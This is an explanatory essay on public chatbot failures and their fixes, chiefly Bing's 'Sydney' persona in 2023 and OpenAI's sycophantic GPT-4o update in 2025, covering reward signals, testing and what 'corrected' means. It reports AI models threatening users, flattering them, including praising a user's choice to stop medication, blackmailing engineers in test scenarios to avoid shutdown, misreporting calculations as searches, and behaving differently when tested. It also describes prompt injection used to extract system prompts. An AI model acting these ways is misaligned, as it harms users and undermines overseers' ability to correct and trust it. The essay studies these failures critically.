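# Public chatbot failures that were seen and corrected, and what they show about AI risk

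## Chatbot failures after release and two readings of their correction

Several widely used chatbots have misbehaved publicly, and their makers have then changed them, often within days. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users, and Microsoft restricted it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI then withdrew the update.

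Some observers find these episodes reassuring, since users noticed the trouble and the companies reacted quickly, roughly as one would hope from any maker of a new product. Others are worried that the GPT-4o update had done well on OpenAI's tests before release, and that users caught the fault because it was easy to see. The disagreement matters because later systems may do much more damage when they fail, and some of their failures may be harder to spot. Settling it requires knowing what a company changes when it "fixes" a chatbot, which depends on how the company built it.

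### Building and releasing a chatbot

In the first stage, called pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in almost any style, but it does not consistently answer questions or behave like an assistant.

Post-training supplies those habits. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the base model to imitate good answers written by humans or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the network to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely.

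A score of this sort is a reward signal, and OpenAI uses many at once. They measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The weighting matters as much as the choice of signals. In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is one signal's score and each w is its weight. Adding a new signal then reduces the relative influence of the old ones, even if their weights stay the same.

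Reinforcement learning also strengthens any habit that goes along with a high score, whether or not the developer wanted it. The standard example is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that users may reward a wrong answer for agreeing with them.

The company that runs the chatbot then writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that its software places before every conversation. These instructions might cover the chatbot's tone or how it should handle questions about recent news. The system prompt is ordinary text, so the company can change it without retraining the model.

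As of spring 2025, OpenAI put each new version of a model through several kinds of test before release. It first ran offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of prompts to grade the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. OpenAI tested for deception and hallucination (the invention of false statements) mainly to track progress. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

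All of these tests can miss things. An A/B test that counts approving clicks will tend to favor a flattering model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes other weaknesses in offline evaluations. The prompts may not cover every kind of bad behavior, and the people who write them tend to focus on failures they already know about. Models are also increasingly able to tell when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. OpenAI now also replays past conversations with a candidate model to see how it would have answered, but only release exposes a model to production traffic, the real conversations that users have with it.

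### Three ways to change a chatbot after release

The quickest fix is to change what surrounds the model. A company can rewrite the system prompt or limit the product, as Microsoft did when it capped the length of conversations with Bing. Because the trained network is unchanged, the behavior can come back wherever the instruction or limit is missing. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers who reach a model through its programming interface may get no system prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a command that removes the instruction against mentioning goblins from the company's coding tool Codex, for users who want the goblins back.

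A trained habit may also override an instruction that is still in place. *Beacon* (2025), a study of sycophancy in language models, gave each model an instruction against its most common kind of error, and most of the models became less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had erred mostly on emotionally framed questions. When it was instructed to resist such framing, its accuracy fell from 88% to about 79%. Emotional framing still accounted for more than two thirds of its errors, and a new type of error made up the rest. Large commercial models probably follow instructions better than this one, so the result is weak evidence about how often prompt fixes fail at OpenAI or Microsoft, but it is a reason to test a prompt fix before trusting it.

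A rollback replaces the released version with an earlier one. It works even if nobody understands the fault yet, because the earlier version lacks whatever the new training introduced. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o across its service. But the earlier version has its own faults, which may include a milder form of the one that prompted the rollback. The next update may also go wrong in the same way unless the company changes its training procedure.

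Retraining is slower, but it is the only one of these fixes that changes what the network has learned. The developer alters the reward signals, the example answers or other training data, and trains again. The model may then improve only on cases close to those in the new training data. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives figures on this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that Claude would sometimes blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. It trained a model on scenarios much like those in the tests, using responses in which the model had behaved well, but misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the responses to include reasoning about values and ethics, misbehavior fell to 3%.

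The researchers then trained the model to give thoughtful advice to users who themselves faced an ethical dilemma, a situation quite unlike the tests. This improved the model's test results as much as training on close copies of the test scenarios had, with far less data. It also improved the model's results on a broader assessment of its conduct, which the earlier training had not done. Two retrained models can therefore do equally well on the test that exposed the original fault and still behave differently elsewhere.

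### Warning signs and silent failures

A precursor is an earlier, milder or rarer sign of a failure that later becomes serious or widespread. People can usually identify one only after the later failure. For example, some of OpenAI's testers thought that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, and that remark became important because of what followed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a related term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. People can call an event a hazard on the day it happens, because the term doesn't require a later failure.

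Some failures might be silent-onset, giving no recognizable sign before they do serious harm. The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives an invented example in which someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage. The design works in every trial, but nobody thinks to ask whether someone could also use it to make a bomb, and the plans are all over the internet before anyone discovers the problem. The essay also raises the possibility of a system that behaves well in order to deceive the people watching it, in which case even close observation of its behavior would reveal nothing wrong.

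The distinction matters because companies rely heavily on iterative correction, in which they release a system, watch for failures, fix them and release again. Nobody in the debate disputes that this method can deal only with failures that someone notices in time. They disagree about how much we can learn about the failures that would matter most by studying the ones people have noticed.

### The two readings

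On the reassuring reading, the episodes show people finding and fixing AI failures as they appear. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the general case for this view. The company expects AI to advance through a series of increasingly useful systems rather than in one sudden jump, so it expects to learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Under those conditions, it argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Millions of users will try things that no tester would have thought of, while the systems are still weak enough for mistakes to be tolerable. Release under observation is therefore part of the safety process, and a fault that gets past the tests is no great scandal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) likewise says that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behavior, so a developer also needs close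 monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. Each failure can then become a test for the next model, though OpenAI adds that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

On the alarming reading, the episodes show that failures slip past testing, and they reveal little about failures that nobody sees. The public record contains the conspicuous cases because those are the ones users could complain about. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* compares this to a software company that pays its developers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. Some bugs get fixed, but other parts of the software just stop reporting errors, so the dashboard looks better while the customers' problems continue. The essay argues that training on human approval works in the same way, because it removes the faults people notice and favors the ones they overlook.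 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had a similar worry about GPT-4o. He told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that a developer might only teach the model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, objects that adding a test for sycophancy does nothing about other failures that nobody tests for. A long run of successful corrections could therefore coincide with a growing number of undetected faults.

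### What "corrected" can mean

Both readings concern failures that companies have corrected, but "corrected" can mean different things. Adler titled a piece *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* after OpenAI had already withdrawn the update. Older industries have had to define correction more carefully. In *Corrective and Preventive Actions*, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) training lecture for medical device makers, the speaker uses the example of a misspelled word on a slide. Changing the word is a correction. Finding out why misspellings reach the slides, and adding a spell-check when he prepares them, is a corrective action because it deals with the cause. He must then check that the spell-check works and doesn't spoil other words. Under the FDA's manual for its own laboratories, *Corrective Action* (2019), staff must also open a new investigation if the fault returns and ask whether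 they had found the true cause.

For chatbots, this suggests four separate claims that someone might make in calling a failure corrected.

In the weakest sense, a chatbot failure is corrected when the behavior stops, so that users no longer run into it or a test that used to produce it no longer does. A change to the system prompt may be enough for that.

A stronger claim is that the developer found the cause. The developer could support this by identifying a particular reward signal, instruction or body of data and showing that changing it alone changes the behavior. Outsiders can rarely check this, and the developer may not be sure of the cause either. OpenAI wrote only that several changes to GPT-4o "may have played a part" in combination, and Ezell and colleagues cite the case as one where the cause was not obvious even to the company.

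A developer that has found the cause of a failure can claim to have removed it only after changing the reward signal, data or instruction responsible, both in the version now running and in the process that produces new models. A rollback alone is not enough, because it withdraws the faulty version from users but may leave in place the training procedure that produced it.

The last claim is that later models stayed free of the fault. This is harder to establish for a chatbot than for a medical device, whose maker can watch a fairly stable production line. AI developers change their data and reward signals from one model to the next, so an old fault can return for a new reason. They may also find the cause of a fault too late to keep it out of the next model. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found out where the goblins came from.

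A company can achieve some of these without the others, and it may announce a fix without making clear which ones it means. The same four questions therefore apply to each of the five episodes below: Sydney, the GPT-4o update, the failures of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025, the goblins, and GPT-5.1's habit of using a web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search, which OpenAI named "calculator hacking".

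## Bing's "Sydney" persona, 2022–2023

### The complaint of November 2022

Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot on February 7, 2023, but people outside the company had already used Sydney. On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reports that the trouble began when Gupta compared the chatbot to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes another reply: "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

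The Microsoft representative who answered the thread seemed not to know what Gupta was talking about. The thread drew little notice until February 20, 2023, when Ben Schmidt, who worked at the cartography company Nomic, posted about it. By then, newspapers had already reported similar conversations. Mollman could not authenticate Gupta's quotations, but they closely resemble what other people published in February, and a hoaxer in November would have had nothing to imitate.

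Semafor noted that Microsoft had not at first disclosed its tests in India or what it had learned from them. The company then told the Verge, a technology news site, that Sydney was the old codename of a chat feature it had begun testing there in late 2020, and that those tests had informed the new Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft executive on the Bing team, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". His claim can't be right, because Gupta's thread was on Microsoft's own website. The complaint probably never got from the support forum to the engineers. If so, having someone read the forum would have helped more than a better test.

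In 2016 Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay and quickly withdrew it because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in February 2023 that Tay had been a catalyzing event and that the company then had to solve such problems to avoid repeating its mistakes.

It is unclear which model Gupta was talking to. If it was an older Microsoft model, the complaint was a warning about the Sydney persona in general, but if it was an early GPT-4, the complaint was a warning about the system Microsoft was about to launch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 (reprinted in the NZ Herald) that some OpenAI employees believed the India tests had used GPT-4, then unreleased. He said he had been told that Microsoft lacked approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The board learned of the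 tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, he said, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the joint safety board had approved it. Microsoft dates the board's review processes to 2021, so it is unclear what this predecessor was.

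Later reporting mostly supports Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, also describes a GPT-4 test in India without the board's approval. A *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026 also reported an unreviewed release there. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. This report warrants some caution because Madhyamam is a regional news outlet and the confirmation reverses a flat denial. If it is correct, people at both companies could have known before February that this model behaved strangely with real users. Even then, Gupta's conversation may not have been with GPT-4, since Parakhin described the tests as a series of gradual changes from one model to the next.

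### The conversations of February 2023

Screenshots began to spread within about a week of the launch. One user asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing nearby. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023) recounts that Bing refused to give listings, claiming that it was still 2022 and the film wasn't out yet. When the user corrected it, the chatbot called the user "unreasonable and stubborn". It also suggested that the user's phone might have a virus.

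Marvin von Hagen, a German student, posted on Twitter what appeared to be Bing's system prompt. People obtained such prompts through prompt injection, writing a message that gets a model to ignore or reveal its instructions. When von Hagen later asked Bing about himself, it searched the web and found his post. The chatbot called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and told him that its rules mattered more than not harming him.

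Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, had the two-hour conversation that made Sydney famous. The chatbot told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married. Mollman (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the exchange left Roose "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened".

The users provoked the chatbot to very different degrees. Roose had asked it to imagine its darkest wishes and pressed it for more, and von Hagen had published its instructions. The person looking for a cinema had only been right about what year it was. Provocation therefore doesn't easily explain the *Avatar* exchange, or Gupta's, if comparing a chatbot to a robot doesn't count as provocation.

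The evidence is mostly screenshots. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected some of them in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* and said he could not be certain that all were real. He thought most or all were, since they shared quirks, such as heavy repetition, that a human would find hard to fake. The screenshots show what text the model produced but, as several readers of Hubinger's post pointed out, not that anything in the network corresponded to a plan to hurt von Hagen. Bing also had no means of carrying out such a plan. The practical harm was that Bing insulted and frightened some of its users.

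### Microsoft's account and its restrictions

After a week of public testing, Microsoft published its first explanation, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. Most of the news was good. Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given Bing's AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, and it planned to improve live sports scores and financial figures. It also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone".

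Microsoft offered two reasons. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. The company thought the second problem took a lot of prompting and that most people would never encounter it.

Parakhin was more specific on Twitter. He wrote that the system had a "tagging issue" and that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what. It could then begin to predict the user's next message instead of answering the last one. A model trained to continue text will tend to continue an argument, so a few rude messages from a user could produce rude ones from Bing.

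Microsoft began by limiting the length of conversations. On February 17 it capped users at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* explains that the software would also clear the context after each session so that old conversations could not affect new ones. The company said the large majority of users found their answer within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Parakhin conceded that the cap was not the best fix, "just the fastest".

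Bing also began to refuse questions about its feelings or about Sydney, replying with some version of "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation."

Many users complained that the cap made the product worse. On February 21, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing and Edge* that it was raising the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and promised to raise them further. It then added three tone settings, Precise, Balanced and Creative, which let users choose between short, search-like answers and longer, chattier ones. By the end of March the limits were 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit*.

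Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft likewise wrote that internal testing would not typically produce such long and intricate conversations, and that it had opened the preview to find these cases. Microsoft had done a good deal of testing before the launch, and the way it tested gives this claim some support. Sarah Bird, who led its responsible AI engineering, said at the launch event that her team had the new OpenAI model play a hostile user in thousands of simulated conversations with Bing and then grade the results. Her main example was a user seeking help to plan an attack on a school. A chatbot could pass that test for a known danger and still tell a journalist it loved him. Parakhin said later that the simulated users were less creative than real ones and "very nice by default".

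But "impossible to discover in the lab" is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because Gupta had discovered the problem in ordinary use eleven weeks before the launch. Any tester could also have chatted for two hours, but Microsoft had not thought to test long conversations.

### Competing explanations

Microsoft's explanation fits some of the evidence. Roose's conversation was very long, and reports of the worst behavior declined after the cap. But it doesn't explain why Bing behaved so much worse than ChatGPT. People had long conversations with ChatGPT too, and many tried hard to make it misbehave, but it rarely became hostile toward them unless they had asked it to play a villain. Long conversations were probably one of the conditions under which the fault appeared, but the fault itself must have come from something about this particular model or its training.

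Hubinger's main conclusion was that Microsoft and OpenAI had done a surprisingly poor job of fine-tuning. One reply to his post suggested that Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer turns their preferences into a reward signal. A chatbot trained only to imitate examples of good conversations gets little practice at recovering from bad ones. When a conversation turns hostile, it no longer resembles those examples, and the model may instead imitate the many hostile exchanges in its pretraining data. RLHF can correct this because it trains the model using scores for its own answers, including bad ones.

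The evidence for this is circumstantial but fairly good. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had advised against integrating the model without training it further. Bird's description of the safety work mentioned fine-tuning, simulated conversations and automatic classification, but not RLHF. When a Twitter user asked in March what the new tone settings changed, Parakhin listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" along with different prompts, which may mean that RLHF was a recent addition. Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, told the *Atlantic* that GPT-4, when fresh from training, had tended to be "a bit of a mirror". His description is very close to what Microsoft said about tone, and OpenAI used human ratings to help reduce such behavior in its own version.

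The claim that Bing's RLHF was weak or misdirected is easier to defend than the claim that it was missing. Charles Duhigg's later *New Yorker* article about Microsoft describes hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers from the company's version of GPT-4, and calls the method RLHF. Duhigg relied heavily on Microsoft sources, and some of this work may have taken place after the launch. Microsoft may also have used RLHF before the launch but done too little of it, or aimed it at dangerous requests rather than at Bing's manners.

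Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot only ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, and was eager to beat Google to an AI search engine. Haste could explain why Microsoft went ahead with a model that OpenAI considered undertrained, and perhaps why nobody followed up the reports from India. This is compatible with the other explanations, since haste leads to failure by causing a company to leave something specific undone.

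Microsoft had said that Bing's model was more powerful than ChatGPT's. Hubinger also raised what he called the "scary hypothesis", that if Bing's model was new and larger, this kind of failure might be harder to train out of larger models. He cited *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a paper he had worked on at Anthropic, in which larger models more often gave answers expressing a wish for self-preservation or power. On this view, Sydney would be a sign that each new generation of models would be harder to correct than the last.

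He was right about the model. On March 14, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, GeekWire reported that Microsoft had confirmed Bing had been running an early version of it all along. But OpenAI put its own, further-trained GPT-4 into ChatGPT that same day, and no comparable series of threats followed. This counts against the idea that a model of that size must behave like Sydney, or that training could not deal with the problem. The comparison isn't clean, because the two products also had different system prompts and Bing was reading search results. Hubinger's paper also found that RLHF could itself make models express more of the worrying attitudes, so it doesn't simply recommend more RLHF.

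Bing's system prompt and live search probably contributed as well. Its refusals often included the phrase "confidential and permanent", which apparently came from the prompt's secrecy rules. An instruction to guard those rules may have made the chatbot quicker to treat a curious user as an attacker. Live search also brought in new material that could trigger offended replies, such as von Hagen's post.

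The most plausible account combines several of these. Microsoft rushed to release an early GPT-4 that had too little of the right post-training and was connected to a search engine, and the model was most likely to go wrong when conversations became long or argumentative. Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI can say how much each factor mattered.

Microsoft's and OpenAI's public statements don't establish what caused Sydney's behavior. Microsoft's official explanation in February gave only the two reasons about long sessions and tone, introduced by "We believe". A post on February 21 by Jordi Ribas, who oversaw search and AI, repeated the point about long sessions. Neither cited an experiment as support or addressed the November complaint. Later writers have had to piece together the training history from tweets, interviews and leaks, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that neither company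 published a full diagnosis.

### How far Microsoft corrected the fault

The behavior largely stopped, and quickly. Within ten days of the launch, Microsoft had made two-hour conversations like Roose's impossible, and by the following week Bing politely refused to answer questions about Sydney. Microsoft had corrected the fault in the weakest sense of the word, and the change inconvenienced people who had been using long conversations for ordinary purposes.

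The cap on turns can't be the only reason the Sydney persona rarely resurfaced. By the end of March, users could have 20 turns in a session, more than the 15 questions at which Microsoft said the trouble began. Parakhin's remark about the tone settings suggests that the prompts and the models themselves had also changed by then.

Some of the change was only on the surface. *A Fascinating Chat with New Bing* (2023) reports that when an earlier conversation was repeated on March 25, Bing would start to answer a question about its reasoning, then cut itself off and ask to change the subject. Another user watched several hundred words of a story disappear and a refusal take their place. A separate filter probably read the answers as they appeared and deleted any that looked wrong. If so, the model was still producing text that Microsoft didn't want people to see, and the company had got better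 at hiding it.

Microsoft only partly identified the cause. It found that long conversations made the behavior more likely, and limiting their length did reduce the behavior, which is some evidence that length mattered. But Microsoft did not show why this model responded to long conversations as it did, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it removed the cause. Newer and better-trained versions of GPT-4 may well have removed it, since Microsoft said that Bing would benefit from OpenAI's updates. That would be a real repair, but it would not show that anybody had understood why Sydney behaved as it did.

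### Sydney in later models

Sydney's fame complicates the question of whether later models stayed free of the fault. News articles, forum posts and tweets reproduced its conversations at length, and AI developers collect such pages to train new models. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, an essay mainly about why people dismiss such episodes as funny bugs, Gwern argues that this allowed the persona to persist outside Bing.

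If a model's pretraining data contain many transcripts in which a chatbot named Sydney declares its love and threatens people, the model learns to imitate Sydney, much as it learns to imitate Sherlock Holmes. Post-training doesn't necessarily erase the character, which might reappear if a user mentions Sydney or steers the conversation into a similar situation.

A chatbot with live search can pick up the character even faster, without any training. Bing was soon retrieving online discussions of Sydney when users asked about Sydney, and the software added that text to the model's input.

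Gwern lists three systems in which users had reported Sydney-like behavior by mid-2024: Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Microsoft Copilot (the later name of Bing's chatbot), and, most strikingly, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The theory would predict the Llama case, because Meta had gathered a great deal of web text, the model was large enough to retain fairly rare material, and a base model has had no post-training to hide the persona. Gwern also expected Sydney to be stronger in Llama 4, because many of the original conversations survive only as screenshots and that model would be trained on images as well as text.

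These reports are anecdotes, and some are stronger evidence than others. When someone names Sydney and Llama plays the part, this shows that Llama was trained on text about Sydney. It is weak evidence of how Llama would treat a person looking for cinema times. The Copilot reports are more worrying for users but weaker evidence for the theory, since Copilot is Bing's direct successor and could have kept the fault through Microsoft's own training or prompts. Claude 3 Opus had no such connection, and some of the reported behavior seems to have been spontaneous. But people tend to post their strangest conversations, and whether an outburst is "Sydney-like" is a matter of judgment.

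A later model's resemblance to Sydney is also only limited evidence that it learned from the published transcripts, because the original Sydney arose without them. Fiction about hostile machines, ordinary online quarrels and careless post-training were evidently enough to produce it, and they could produce similar behavior in a later model. To test whether the transcripts made a difference, a researcher could train two otherwise identical models, removing every mention of Sydney from one model's data, and count how often each became threatening unprompted. If that isn't practical, the researcher could compare similar models whose training data end before and after February 2023.

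Some writers treat the matter as settled anyway. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in April 2026 that the India test had "permanent ramifications" because it embedded the concept of Sydney in the training data. He gave no evidence that this affected behavior, and the widely shared transcripts came from the public launch, not from India. Later models have almost certainly learned about Sydney. It is reasonable to suspect that this makes them behave worse in normal use, but the anecdotes don't establish it.

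If the suspicion is right, Microsoft could not have completed the correction alone. It could retrain Bing and remove Sydney from its own training data, but it could not remove the transcripts from the web or from Meta's and Anthropic's training data. Each developer would have to filter them out itself. Gwern expects that without such filtering, even well-behaved commercial models will retain some ability to imitate Sydney, though users may need a lot of deliberate prompting to bring it out.

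## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback

OpenAI published much more about its faulty GPT-4o update than Microsoft did about Sydney, including a day-by-day account and a tentative diagnosis. Later newspaper reporting added some of what the company left out. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had retrained it several times to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. The company expected the late April 2025 update to be fairly subtle.

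### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed better problem-solving in science and mathematics, a change to when the model saved memories about a user, and "subtle changes" to the way it responded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". He also conceded that it "glazes too much", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*. "Glazing" is slang for excessive flattery.

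Users soon posted examples. One reported that ChatGPT had advised putting $30,000 into a plan to sell, literally, "shit on a stick". Willison (2025) quotes the reply, which called the idea genius and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". Another user said they had told the chatbot that they had decided to stop taking their medication. It replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey", according to Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. These examples come from users' own posts, and OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case, but it soon confirmed the general pattern.

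OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. On Sunday, April 27, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (post reproduced in Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, replacing instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

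This edit was a stopgap, though it briefly looked like the whole explanation. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now "found an antidote". Willison, who had compared the two prompts, later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" phrase was not the cause, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer.

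On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which dated from late March and was also one of the updates that Altman had just called too sycophantic. The rollback took about a day, to keep the service stable, and free users got the old version before paying ones. OpenAI published a short explanation on Tuesday, April 29, and a longer one on Friday, May 2.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

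In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", meaning roughly whether a user liked an answer when it appeared. The second was more detailed.

OpenAI prepares an update by developing many small adjustments to the training process, testing them separately, and then combining them in one model. The changes for the April update, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, included better use of user feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and did not say what the primary signal measured.

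An invented example shows how a new signal can tip the balance toward flattery without anyone touching the primary one. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can write either a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6, so training favors candor. The developer then adds a user-approval score, which is 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one, and gives it a weight of 0.6 against the primary signal's weight of 1. The totals become:

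- candid: 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.10
- flattering: 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.14

The flattering answer now scores higher. It would do so at any weight above 0.5, because at 0.5 its lead of 0.4 in approval adds 0.2, which equals its deficit on the primary signal.

In the same example, two changes might pass separate tests but fail together. Suppose the developer is more cautious and gives approval a weight of only 0.3, but new training data teaches the model to flatter more persuasively, so the flattering answer now scores 0.7 on the primary signal.

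| Change made | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Approval score only | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| New data only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.97 |

A developer who tested either change alone would find the candid answer still ahead.

Training can turn a reward lead of a few hundredths into a large difference in how often a model gives each answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze an idealized form of reinforcement learning that multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The first version of the example has an approval weight of 0.6. If the model starts out giving the two answers equally often and β is 10, training on the primary reward alone cuts the flattering answer's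 share from 50% to about 12%. Training that includes the approval score instead raises it from 50% to about 60%, or to about 88% if β is 50.

In general, agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common on a given question exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the correcting ones. Because the exponential gives the most weight to the highest scores, a few agreeing answers with exceptional rewards can make agreement more common even if correcting answers score better on average. The effect almost disappears if the model hardly ever agrees with the false belief to begin with. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoring agreement were common and that they changed the model's behavior in every configuration tried.

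This makes OpenAI's diagnosis plausible, but the company did not publish the experiment that would confirm it, which is to retrain the same model without the thumbs signal and see whether the flattery goes away. Its employees may have done something similar. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that teams examined the components of the update and found a single cause, which was that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This explanation is simpler than the one involving several interacting changes, and the two may not be fully consistent.

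It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on them earlier, since it had collected them for years. But OpenAI described such feedback in its April 29 post as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. Perhaps only the use of the ratings as a separate reward signal was new.

The diagnosis also depends on users preferring flattery, and the evidence for that is weaker than one might expect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta graded how agreeable the answers were in three public datasets of human preferences. The preferred and rejected answers were often equally agreeable. When they differed, the preferred answer was more often the agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third.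 Much of this preference for agreement was harmless, because the user had said something true.

A result from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, fits the GPT-4o case better. The margin there was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. It was slightly negative in a dataset whose annotators came from five countries and worked under a different procedure. Chatbot Arena is probably closer to ChatGPT's feedback, because its voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. A thumbs-up is an even cruder signal, since the user sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with. A moderate bias concentrated in personal conversations would be enough for OpenAI's explanation to hold.

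Memory may have contributed more to the sycophancy than OpenAI suggested. The company said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. They did not study the April update, so their result shows only that a change to memory could have contributed.

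### Why the review let the update through

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety and A/B tested those on some users. A version that employees came to call HH did best. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The share of people who returned each day or week had by then become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT.

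The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same user approval that OpenAI had used to train the model. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for a system that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The more answers it chooses from, the more it favors whatever is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers.

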